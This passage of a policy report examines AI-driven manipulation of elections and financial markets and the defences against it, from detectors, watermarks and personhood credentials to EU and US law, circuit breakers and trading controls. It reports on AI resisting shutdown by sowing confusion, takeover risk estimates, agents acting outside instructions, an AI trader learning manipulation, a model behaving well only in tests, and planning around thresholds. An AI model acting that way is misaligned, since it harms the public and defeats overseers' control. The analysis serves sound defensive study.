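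An AI might have other reasons, such as a large bet on falling prices or a wish to weaken a government that was about to restrict it. It could also cause a crash unintentionally, as the fund company's selling program helped cause one in 2010. This seems the most likely route, because it requires only an AI that pursues some other goal without regard for the damage. AI agents have already acted outside their instructions several times, though no publicly known case involved trying to crash a market or swing an election.

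In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a political reason why an AI might create disorder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening, and ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. The AI would only have to keep people from agreeing on a response, without persuading them of anything in particular.

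Christiano began the lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). If the yearly risk stayed at 10%, the total risk over three years would be about 27%.

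Christiano is unusually well placed to judge. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). His figures are still a personal judgement, because there are no past takeovers to calculate a rate from. They also cover takeover by any route, so the chance of one that depends on manipulating elections or crashing markets is presumably lower.

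## What defences and laws protect public discussion?

Most available defences make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, but none stops a patient operator who runs an AI model on private computers. The law also has large gaps. The European Union regulates AI labels, platforms and political advertising, but its ban on manipulative AI may not cover a chatbot that only changes how people vote. The United States has no federal statute on AI in elections, and a court has struck down California's main laws on the subject.

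### Spotting accounts that act together

Platforms look for coordination by comparing how accounts behave. Two strangers often share the same news story, but rarely the same five obscure links on the same day. If 1 user in 1,000 shares each link, an unrelated account has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of sharing all five. This calculation doesn't apply to members of a genuine campaign, who may all share links that an organiser sent them.

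Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously and open them to public audits. Judging behaviour avoids disputes over who decides what is true. But they expect attackers to train AI swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine movements, so they see detection mainly as a way to raise attackers' costs.

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 1 million accounts are fake, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It would flag 9,000 fakes and 9,900 real users. If the swarm varies its style and the detector catches only half the fakes, real users would outnumber fakes by about two to one among the flagged accounts.

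Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label suspicious posts and let each user hide them. A swarm of AI-run accounts could abuse this system by reporting its opponents as fakes, which is a good reason to prefer labels to automatic bans.

Platforms also have a reason not to look too hard for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour legal mandates, though they warn that a government could use these to punish platforms it dislikes. They suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that don't comply. This would give the owners of app stores a lot of power over public debate.

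### Marking what AI made

Content provenance is signed data attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was edited. A camera or image generator adds the record and signs it cryptographically, and any later change to the picture invalidates the signature. The main standard comes from an industry coalition called C2PA.

The record survives only if every site that handles the file keeps it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with these credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin. A missing record doesn't prove that footage is fake, because most genuine footage has none. Provenance is therefore more useful for defending real material than for exposing fakes. A politician who expects an opponent to call a crowd photograph fake could publish the signed original.

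A watermark hides a signal in the content itself. A text generator can secretly divide its vocabulary in two before choosing each word and favour one half. Someone who knows the divisions can check for the watermark by counting the favoured words. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 of them, while a marked one might contain 140. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts of that length would reach 140 by chance. A marked 20-word post would contain about 14, but about 6% of human posts of that length would contain at least as many. Watermarks therefore work worst on short posts, and fake accounts can use those as easily as long ones.

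In a trial that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2024, covering nearly 20 million replies from Gemini, users rated watermarked text as highly as unwatermarked text. But rewording or translating a text weakens the watermark, and other AI models can remove invisible watermarks from images. Someone who runs a downloadable model can also leave the watermark out.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

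In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described "personhood credentials", which would limit how many accounts one operator can open. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, gives someone a credential after checking that they are a real person who does not already have one. When that person joins a platform, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same on that platform but differs on every other. The platform can use the code to block a second account from the same person, but cannot learn their name from it.

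The credential does not show who writes the posts, so its owner could lend it to an AI or sell it. If people sold theirs for $20, an operator could buy 5,000 for $100,000. The most ambitious project in Russia's Fish Food operation had six times that budget. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest repeating the checks periodically and charging a token subscription. At $1 a month, 5,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year, which would deter spammers more than governments.

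South Korea tried a cruder method in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify commenters' legal identities. Abusive comments fell only slightly, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012 because it restricted free speech. Real-name rules are most dangerous for people like the Chinese dissidents whom state-linked operators harassed, because a leaked name can lead the authorities to their families.

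Platforms can also show information about an account without identifying its owner. In November 2025, X began showing the country where each account was based, and users soon found that some popular political accounts posing as American were run from abroad. The location can be wrong for people who travel, and cheap software can disguise it.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published tests of short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. In a trial on YouTube, people shown a video as an advertisement were about 5 percentage points more likely to identify the trick when tested within a day. The trial did not measure whether they believed fewer falsehoods or voted differently.

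Training people to be suspicious can also make them reject true claims. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones.

Prebunking may help less against chatbots, which persuade largely with claims and arguments. Lin's participants were not protected by knowing that a chatbot would try to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias was better at reducing persuasion, but ChatGPT was correcting a misconception, so the warning helped preserve it. Partisans could use similar warnings to discredit any accurate source.

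### AI as a fact-checker

AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The theories were mostly about well-documented subjects, and the participants had agreed to a conversation.

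Short verdicts on news stories worked less well in an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, published the same year. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. An AI fact-checker is likely to be unsure about the stories that matter most before an election, such as the hours-old accusation against James Talarico.

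Schroeder and colleagues discuss going further, with "defensive agents" that post clearly labelled corrections once someone has verified manipulation. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow the agents only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. A government that wanted to misuse them would also have good reason to weaken the oversight first.

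### An observatory for influence operations

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would combine what AI companies and social platforms each know about an influence operation. The network would agree on common standards of evidence and give approved researchers secure access to limited data, with users' privacy protected. Journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence that technical signals miss. An impartial body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

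Schroeder and colleagues also want to reduce the profits from manipulation. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These measures should work better against commercial services like the one Anthropic exposed in 2025 than against a state that doesn't need to make money.

The observatory would need data from companies that may not want to share it, and protection from politicians whose supporters it exposes. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped write *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, largely wound down in 2024 after facing lawsuits and congressional inquiries over allegations that it helped censor conservatives. An international network would be harder for one country's politicians to shut down, but its members might take longer to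 agree on who was behind an operation.

### What AI companies do

AI companies mostly act against manipulation by setting rules for users and banning those who break them. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic has outside experts test how well its models follow its usage policy, and lists election integrity among the risks it studies.

Account bans interrupt an operation, and other companies can learn what to look for from the published investigations. But a company cannot ban someone from a model that runs on that person's own computer. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi may have used such a model to go ahead without ChatGPT.

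Under a risk threshold, which applies earlier than a ban, a company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them before release, and adds safeguards if the model has them. The three leading developers have treated manipulation differently.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework | A separate compliance document lists manipulation but sets no levels for it |
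| Google | Added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Keeps the threshold, with a higher level of security |
| Anthropic | Included manipulation in its compliance framework | Still assesses it there, but has no threshold for it in its voluntary policy |

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It pointed to its work on C2PA and on provenance laws in Florida and California.

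One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation defended it, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That defence is weaker now that large randomised trials measure persuasion fairly well. Persuasion fits the last criterion less well, because most of its effect on opinions fades within months. But election results usually stand even after the effect has faded. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was considering only mundane, reversible kinds of persuasion, and that future systems may not be limited to those.

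OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws. It names influence operations and election interference as systemic risks. It sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring suits influence operations, which leave traces in users' requests. It would help less if the model itself were slanted, because users would be asking ordinary questions. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

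Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. The definition contains no number, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that shifts opinions by 13 points would qualify. Google recommends enough security to keep such a model from insiders and criminals, but wants stronger protection for AI that automates AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. The mixed results for watermarks, prebunking and fact-checking make the second reason less convincing.

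Google tests AI models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign people to material without AI, a model explicitly steered to manipulate them, or a model steered less directly. Researchers then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour, and assess both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the subject in 15 pages.

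The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic addresses manipulation only in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI has also put manipulation in a compliance document, so legal requirements are probably a large part of why both companies assess it.

Company thresholds have two serious gaps. Google's framework defines misuse as threat actors using its models to cause harm, and treats background checks and access limits as sufficient protection against misuse by insiders. Those measures would not stop the company's own leaders from slanting its assistant. The framework also allows Google to count a release as less risky if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the least careful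 developer lower the standard for everyone.

### European law

Five sets of EU rules apply to AI and public discussion.

| Rules | In effect since | Main requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Probably most effects on votes |
| AI Act's labelling duties | August 2026 | Hidden marks on AI-made content and visible notices on deepfakes | Text on public affairs that an editor has reviewed needs no visible notice |
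| General-purpose AI code | August 2025 | Developers who sign must assess manipulation by their most powerful models | Smaller models |
| Digital Services Act | February 2024 | The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections | Private messages, and smaller platforms |
| Political advertising regulation | October 2025 | Advertisements must name their sponsor, and advertisers face limits on targeting | Unpaid posts |

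The ban on manipulation is harder to apply than its broad wording suggests. If a company ran the chatbot from the eight-week stealth experiment, the chatbot's hidden instruction would seem to be a deceptive technique. A regulator would still have to show that it impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, changed what they decided and was likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and to financial interests, and a changed vote is neither. A court could read "harm" more widely, but a company could reasonably argue that it had only made a case for a policy.

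The Act separately classes AI meant to influence votes as "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties will not apply until December 2027. They exclude tools whose output voters never see directly, so they would probably not cover the simulated voters that American campaigns used in 2026 to test their messages.

Companies whose image and text generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks to the output. Placing this duty on the companies makes sense because a secret propagandist would not add a label voluntarily. The requirement does little about older downloadable models, which people can keep using without marks.

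The general-purpose AI code addresses the worries about superintelligence most directly. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make important decisions. It also mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so it could cover an AI adviser that slowly misleads a minister. However, developers do much of the assessment themselves, and OpenAI's lack of levels for manipulation suggests that this assessment can be superficial. Anthropic announced that it would sign the code, while Meta refused.

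The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act 11 days after Romania annulled its presidential election. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for using paid blue ticks that misled users about who was behind an account and for obstructing researchers who wanted data. American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. That objection is weak against those two charges because neither required X to remove posts. It is stronger against the Act's general duty to reduce risks to elections. That duty is vague and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a platform may delete lawful posts to be safe.

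Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU because they considered its political advertising regulation unworkable. Without labelled advertisements on those platforms, campaigns have more reason to rely on unpaid posts, where AI accounts are hardest to spot.

### American law

No federal law governs AI in elections, as Bode and Groome note, but some older rules apply. In February 2024, after the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting "artificial" voices in phone calls covers AI-generated voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The commission's ruling does not cover the same recording on social media.

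More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Some ban deceptive ones for a set period before a vote, and others require a label. The First Amendment limits these laws because it protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose this protection simply because it is false. It reasoned that the usual remedy for a lie is a truthful reply.

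California's law was the most restrictive and had the least success in court. It banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote and allowed satire only if it was labelled. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so in his case it would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such content, because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post.

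The same month, an appeals court rejected Kohls's challenge to Minnesota's ban, but only because he labelled his videos as parody and so did not risk prosecution. The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

The judge's objection to the California law is convincing for a parody that viewers can recognise and opponents can answer, but weaker for a realistic fake that appears the night before polling day, when a reply would come too late. Narrower laws probably have a better chance in court. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how or when to vote. Such a ban would cover a deepfake of an election official announcing the wrong date, but not most of the AI advertisements of 2026.

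The newer state laws on advanced AI barely address manipulation. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risks". The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes its developer's or user's control. A stolen election would count only if it happened in one of these ways and caused that much harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and has the same gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in their SB 53 frameworks, which is more than the law requires.

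### Fewer warnings from Washington

Federal agencies can warn local officials about foreign propaganda, which helps protect public discussion without regulating speech. During the 2024 election, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. In 2026 the agency was largely absent, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that the channels for warning officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence in February 2025.

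The Trump administration and its allies say that earlier federal work on disinformation became a way to censor Americans. An agency that tells platforms which posts are foreign lies could use the same contacts against domestic critics. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit about such contacts without deciding whether they were lawful. But warning a county clerk that a fake video of her polling station is spreading does not remove anyone's post, and ending those warnings seems unlikely to protect free speech.

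AI companies have not made up for the lack of federal law. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst cited by Bode and Groome, says the companies and election officials communicate poorly, and that many officials lack the time or training to use AI tools themselves. Lia Merivaki, a professor of government, advises states and local officials to write their own rules in the meantime.

### South Korea and China

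South Korea has gone much further than American courts would allow. Since January 2024 it has banned election campaigning with realistic deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. The election commission found 129 suspected violations in less than three weeks. A flat ban is easier to enforce than California's law because officials do not have to decide whether a video deceived anyone. But it also forbids harmless uses, such as the openly labelled AI doubles of candidates that South Korean campaigns used in 2022.

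China has some of the world's strictest labelling rules. Since September 2025, it has required AI-made content to carry visible labels and hidden ones that identify the service that produced it, and platforms must check for them. Yet operators linked to the Chinese state have used AI in influence operations. A labelling law does not restrain a government that exempts its own agents, and the hidden labels could help that government trace its critics.

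## What safeguards protect financial markets?

Financial markets have much stronger automatic defences than public debate does. Exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, brokers must block orders above set limits, and central banks can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash. Most of these safeguards work the same way whether a person, a simple program or an advanced AI caused the trouble, but they work less well against slow manipulation that stays below the limits. The law also has a gap because many manipulation offences depend on intent, and perhaps nobody intended a strategy that an AI discovered by itself.

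### Automatic brakes

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit.

| Market | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% from the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| All US shares | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| One large US company's shares | Price stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, 5% either side of its recent average | Five-minute pause |
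| European shares | Each exchange sets its own limits | Usually a short auction to find a new price |

Until February 2013, the thresholds for halting trading across the US market were higher, at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. The Dow fell about 9% at the worst point of the 2010 flash crash, just short of the first threshold. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% that day, which would now trigger a halt. After the crash, regulators also introduced price bands for single shares, which would block trades at one cent.

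The false alarms described earlier would not have triggered a market-wide halt under today's rules. The hacked Associated Press tweet cut the Dow by only about 1%, and the false tariff report pushed prices up, while only falls trigger these halts. A slow decline can also stay within the bands, because they follow a share's average price over the previous five minutes. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose 22% in half an hour, perhaps without a pause.

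Europe has no market-wide trading halt, as the trading firm Optiver notes in its explainer *5 things you should know about*. EU law requires each exchange to be able to pause trading after a large price move, but in a general sell-off some exchanges might pause while others stay open. The US has a similar weakness at night. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues for extending coordination between the share and futures markets to the hours before the stock exchanges open.

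### Do halts calm a market?

The US market-wide halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | S&P 500 reached −7% | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

These figures come from a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended, meaning that trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed investors, since the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped on three of the four days.

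Two studies of individual trades are moderately encouraging about trading halts. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after reopening, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Both studies found a wider gap between buying and selling prices after the halts, which makes trading more expensive (the WFE result is as reported by Investment Executive).

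Critics of circuit breakers worry about a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. WFE found instead that traders traded less aggressively as a halt approached. But on three of the four days the market hit the limit within six minutes of opening, which left little time for a rush. That leaves only 18 March as a reasonable test, which is very little evidence.

China's new circuit breaker worked much worse in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, its first day, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the pause ending. On 7 January the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. Regulators suspended the rule that evening and later acknowledged a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt. Investors had other reasons to sell,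 such as a falling currency, but the design probably made matters worse, because after the first pause a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the US, the first and second halts are six points apart, and the second lasts only 15 minutes.

A halt in one market can also disrupt another. When the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes in October 2016, a Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures. Some currency dealers used those futures to set their prices. An investigation by central banks found that the pause seemed to have led some of them to stop trading, leaving even fewer buyers.

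### Controls on trading firms

Other rules are meant to stop dangerous orders before they reach the market. Since 2010, the US market access rule has required brokers to check every order automatically against preset limits on the customer's credit and the order's price and size. The broker must control these checks itself rather than rely on the customer's software.

Such controls failed at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Faulty software sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

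Controls can also fail in part. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe fell briefly. Regulators fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised it for having no control that would have rejected the whole order.

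The EU has regulated trading algorithms since 2018, and Britain kept the rules when it left. The rules, which also cover AI trading systems, require firms to test an algorithm before using it, monitor it in real time and have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

But each firm sees only its own orders. If many funds that use the same model sell at the same moment, every order may pass every check, even if the combined sale is large enough to cause a crash.

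### Whose intent counts?

Intent matters a great deal in American law on market manipulation. Cancelling an order, for example, is illegal as spoofing only if the trader already meant to cancel it when placing it. In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, the jury convicted Michael Coscia after the programmer who had built his trading software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy".

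Nobody could give such testimony about the AI in Mizuta's simulation, which learned to push up a share's price although its only goal was profit. An AI is not a legal person, and courts normally work out a company's intent from what its staff knew and wanted. If nobody at the company wanted or expected the manipulation, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, distinguished three situations in a 2024 speech. Someone who builds an AI to manipulate prices is committing fraud. Someone who ignores a foreseeable risk may be reckless, which is enough for many American civil cases. He largely left the third, harm that nobody could have predicted, to the courts. Published experiments like Mizuta's narrow the third situation, because a firm can hardly call a strategy unforeseeable once researchers have described an AI finding it.

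EU law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a trade that gives a false signal about supply or price can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. Regulators can then fine the firm, though criminal charges generally still require intent. Neither system deals easily with algorithms that learn to compete less without communicating, because cartel law depends on an agreement or some other contact between rivals.

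Strict liability would make a firm pay for manipulation by its AI even if it had taken every precaution. But manipulation is hard to define without mentioning purpose, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders and any large purchase moves the price. A very broad rule might drive away the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Strict liability also deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay, which might be a small fraction of the damage from a crash.

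Another approach is to punish managers who supervise their models poorly. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, proposed a demanding version in a 2024 speech he gave in a personal capacity. He argued that a manager who chooses a highly complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any problem caused by the difference (quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*). This seems the most practical of the remedies, because investigators can examine what a manager tested, monitored and ignored without having to establish a model's intent.

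Testing a trading AI before use helps only if the test resembles a real market. A firm that tests its AI only on historical prices, which don't react to the AI's trades, could miss manipulation completely, as Mizuta's fixed-price test suggests. A simulated market that does react is a better test, but a sufficiently capable model might recognise the simulation and behave well until it trades real money.

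### A shutdown switch for AI traders?

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Agents of change* whether market-wide equivalents of circuit breakers or kill switches are needed to limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an AI agent does.

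The need may not be urgent yet. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire, 46% had AI agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many agents trade. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue, though their own jobs give them a reason to think so.

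A switch that stopped all AI trading could itself cause a crash. During a panic, it would remove AI buyers as well as sellers, and in 2010 prices collapsed partly because automated buyers had withdrawn. It would also leave funds holding whatever their AI had bought, with nobody managing the risk. A narrower switch for one faulty model would do less damage, but regulators would need to know which firms were using that model and identify the fault within minutes.

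Breeden also suggested building public policy aims into trading agents' goals. A fund whose AI avoided worsening a panic might earn less than its rivals, so few funds would adopt such aims unless all had to. The Bank is running Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. The project simulates a market in which AI agents manage portfolios, to find out which designs lead them to herd.

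### Preparing for several failures at once

A stress test checks whether banks could survive a hypothetical disaster. British MPs on the Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests, and accused it of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden explained that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and studying how a fall in AI investment might spread. This is a sensible start, but it is not the separate test the MPs requested.

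Testing firms one at a time can miss the danger of shared suppliers. Suppose ten banks use the same cloud company, and each plans to switch to the same rival if that company fails. Each bank might pass its own test, even if the rival has room for only three. Muncaster reports that Andrew Bailey, the Financial Stability Board's chair, urged firms in August 2026 to prepare for disruption that hits several of them or their shared technology at once. Breeden asked authorities to treat such disruption as more likely than before.

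Regulators also want direct oversight of the suppliers. Britain has had rules for "critical third parties" since 2024, and they could cover an AI company. The MPs wanted the government to name the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but by April it had named none. In November 2025 the EU used a similar law to name 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

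### Guarantees, loans and denials

Deposit insurance protects up to $250,000 per customer at each American bank, £120,000 in Britain and €100,000 in the EU. The businesses that pulled their money out of Silicon Valley Bank mostly had large accounts that exceeded the limit. Unlimited cover would remove their reason to run, but banks could then take more risk without worrying their customers. AI agents might help by easily handling the tedious work of spreading a company's money across many banks. A firm with $5 million could insure all of it by using 20 American banks.

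Central-bank loans can stop a run only if they arrive in time. Silicon Valley Bank had not placed enough assets with the Federal Reserve in advance to borrow what it needed. Requiring banks to place assets in advance would matter more if AI agents could empty accounts within hours. In response to the 2022 gilt crisis, the Bank of England opened a facility in January 2025 that can lend to pension funds and insurers against their gilts, so they don't have to sell them in a panic.

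These protections were designed for financial failure. If a cyberattack shuts down a solvent bank's computers, its customers cannot access their money, but deposit insurance doesn't pay because the bank has not failed. Breeden therefore asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as in a Ukrainian wartime scheme.

An official denial takes little effort and can work within minutes, provided people trust the channel. In January 2024, a hacker used the SEC's X account to falsely announce that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after SEC chair Gary Gensler denied the news from his personal account about 15 minutes later. Agencies need a second channel that journalists and trading firms already know how to check.

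### Against an actor that plans ahead

Published thresholds are the easiest safeguard to plan around. A capable AI could keep its trades below them, spread its orders among many brokers, or trade at night. It could also profit from a halt by betting on how prices would move in markets that stayed open, then triggering the halt. Keeping the thresholds secret would not help much, because a patient trader could work them out from past halts. It would also prevent honest traders from knowing the rules.

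The most reliable safeguards work even if nobody detects the attacker. A fund with little debt does not have to sell when prices fall, and an insured depositor has no reason to join a bank run, even if an AI knows about the fund's finances and the deposit insurance. Clean backups and spare capacity have the same advantage. These protections cost money even in years without a crisis, so firms tend to buy too little of them unless regulators require it.

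Some markets have few of these protections. Currencies and government bonds trade mostly between banks and dealers, so no single exchange can halt them. Crypto trades day and night on many platforms, and although each can pause its own trading, no authority can stop them all. Deposit insurance does not cover customers' coins. On Friday 10 October 2025, after US stock exchanges had closed, Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over about a day, crypto platforms automatically closed roughly $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. A convincing fake announcement at that hour could have started the same sales.
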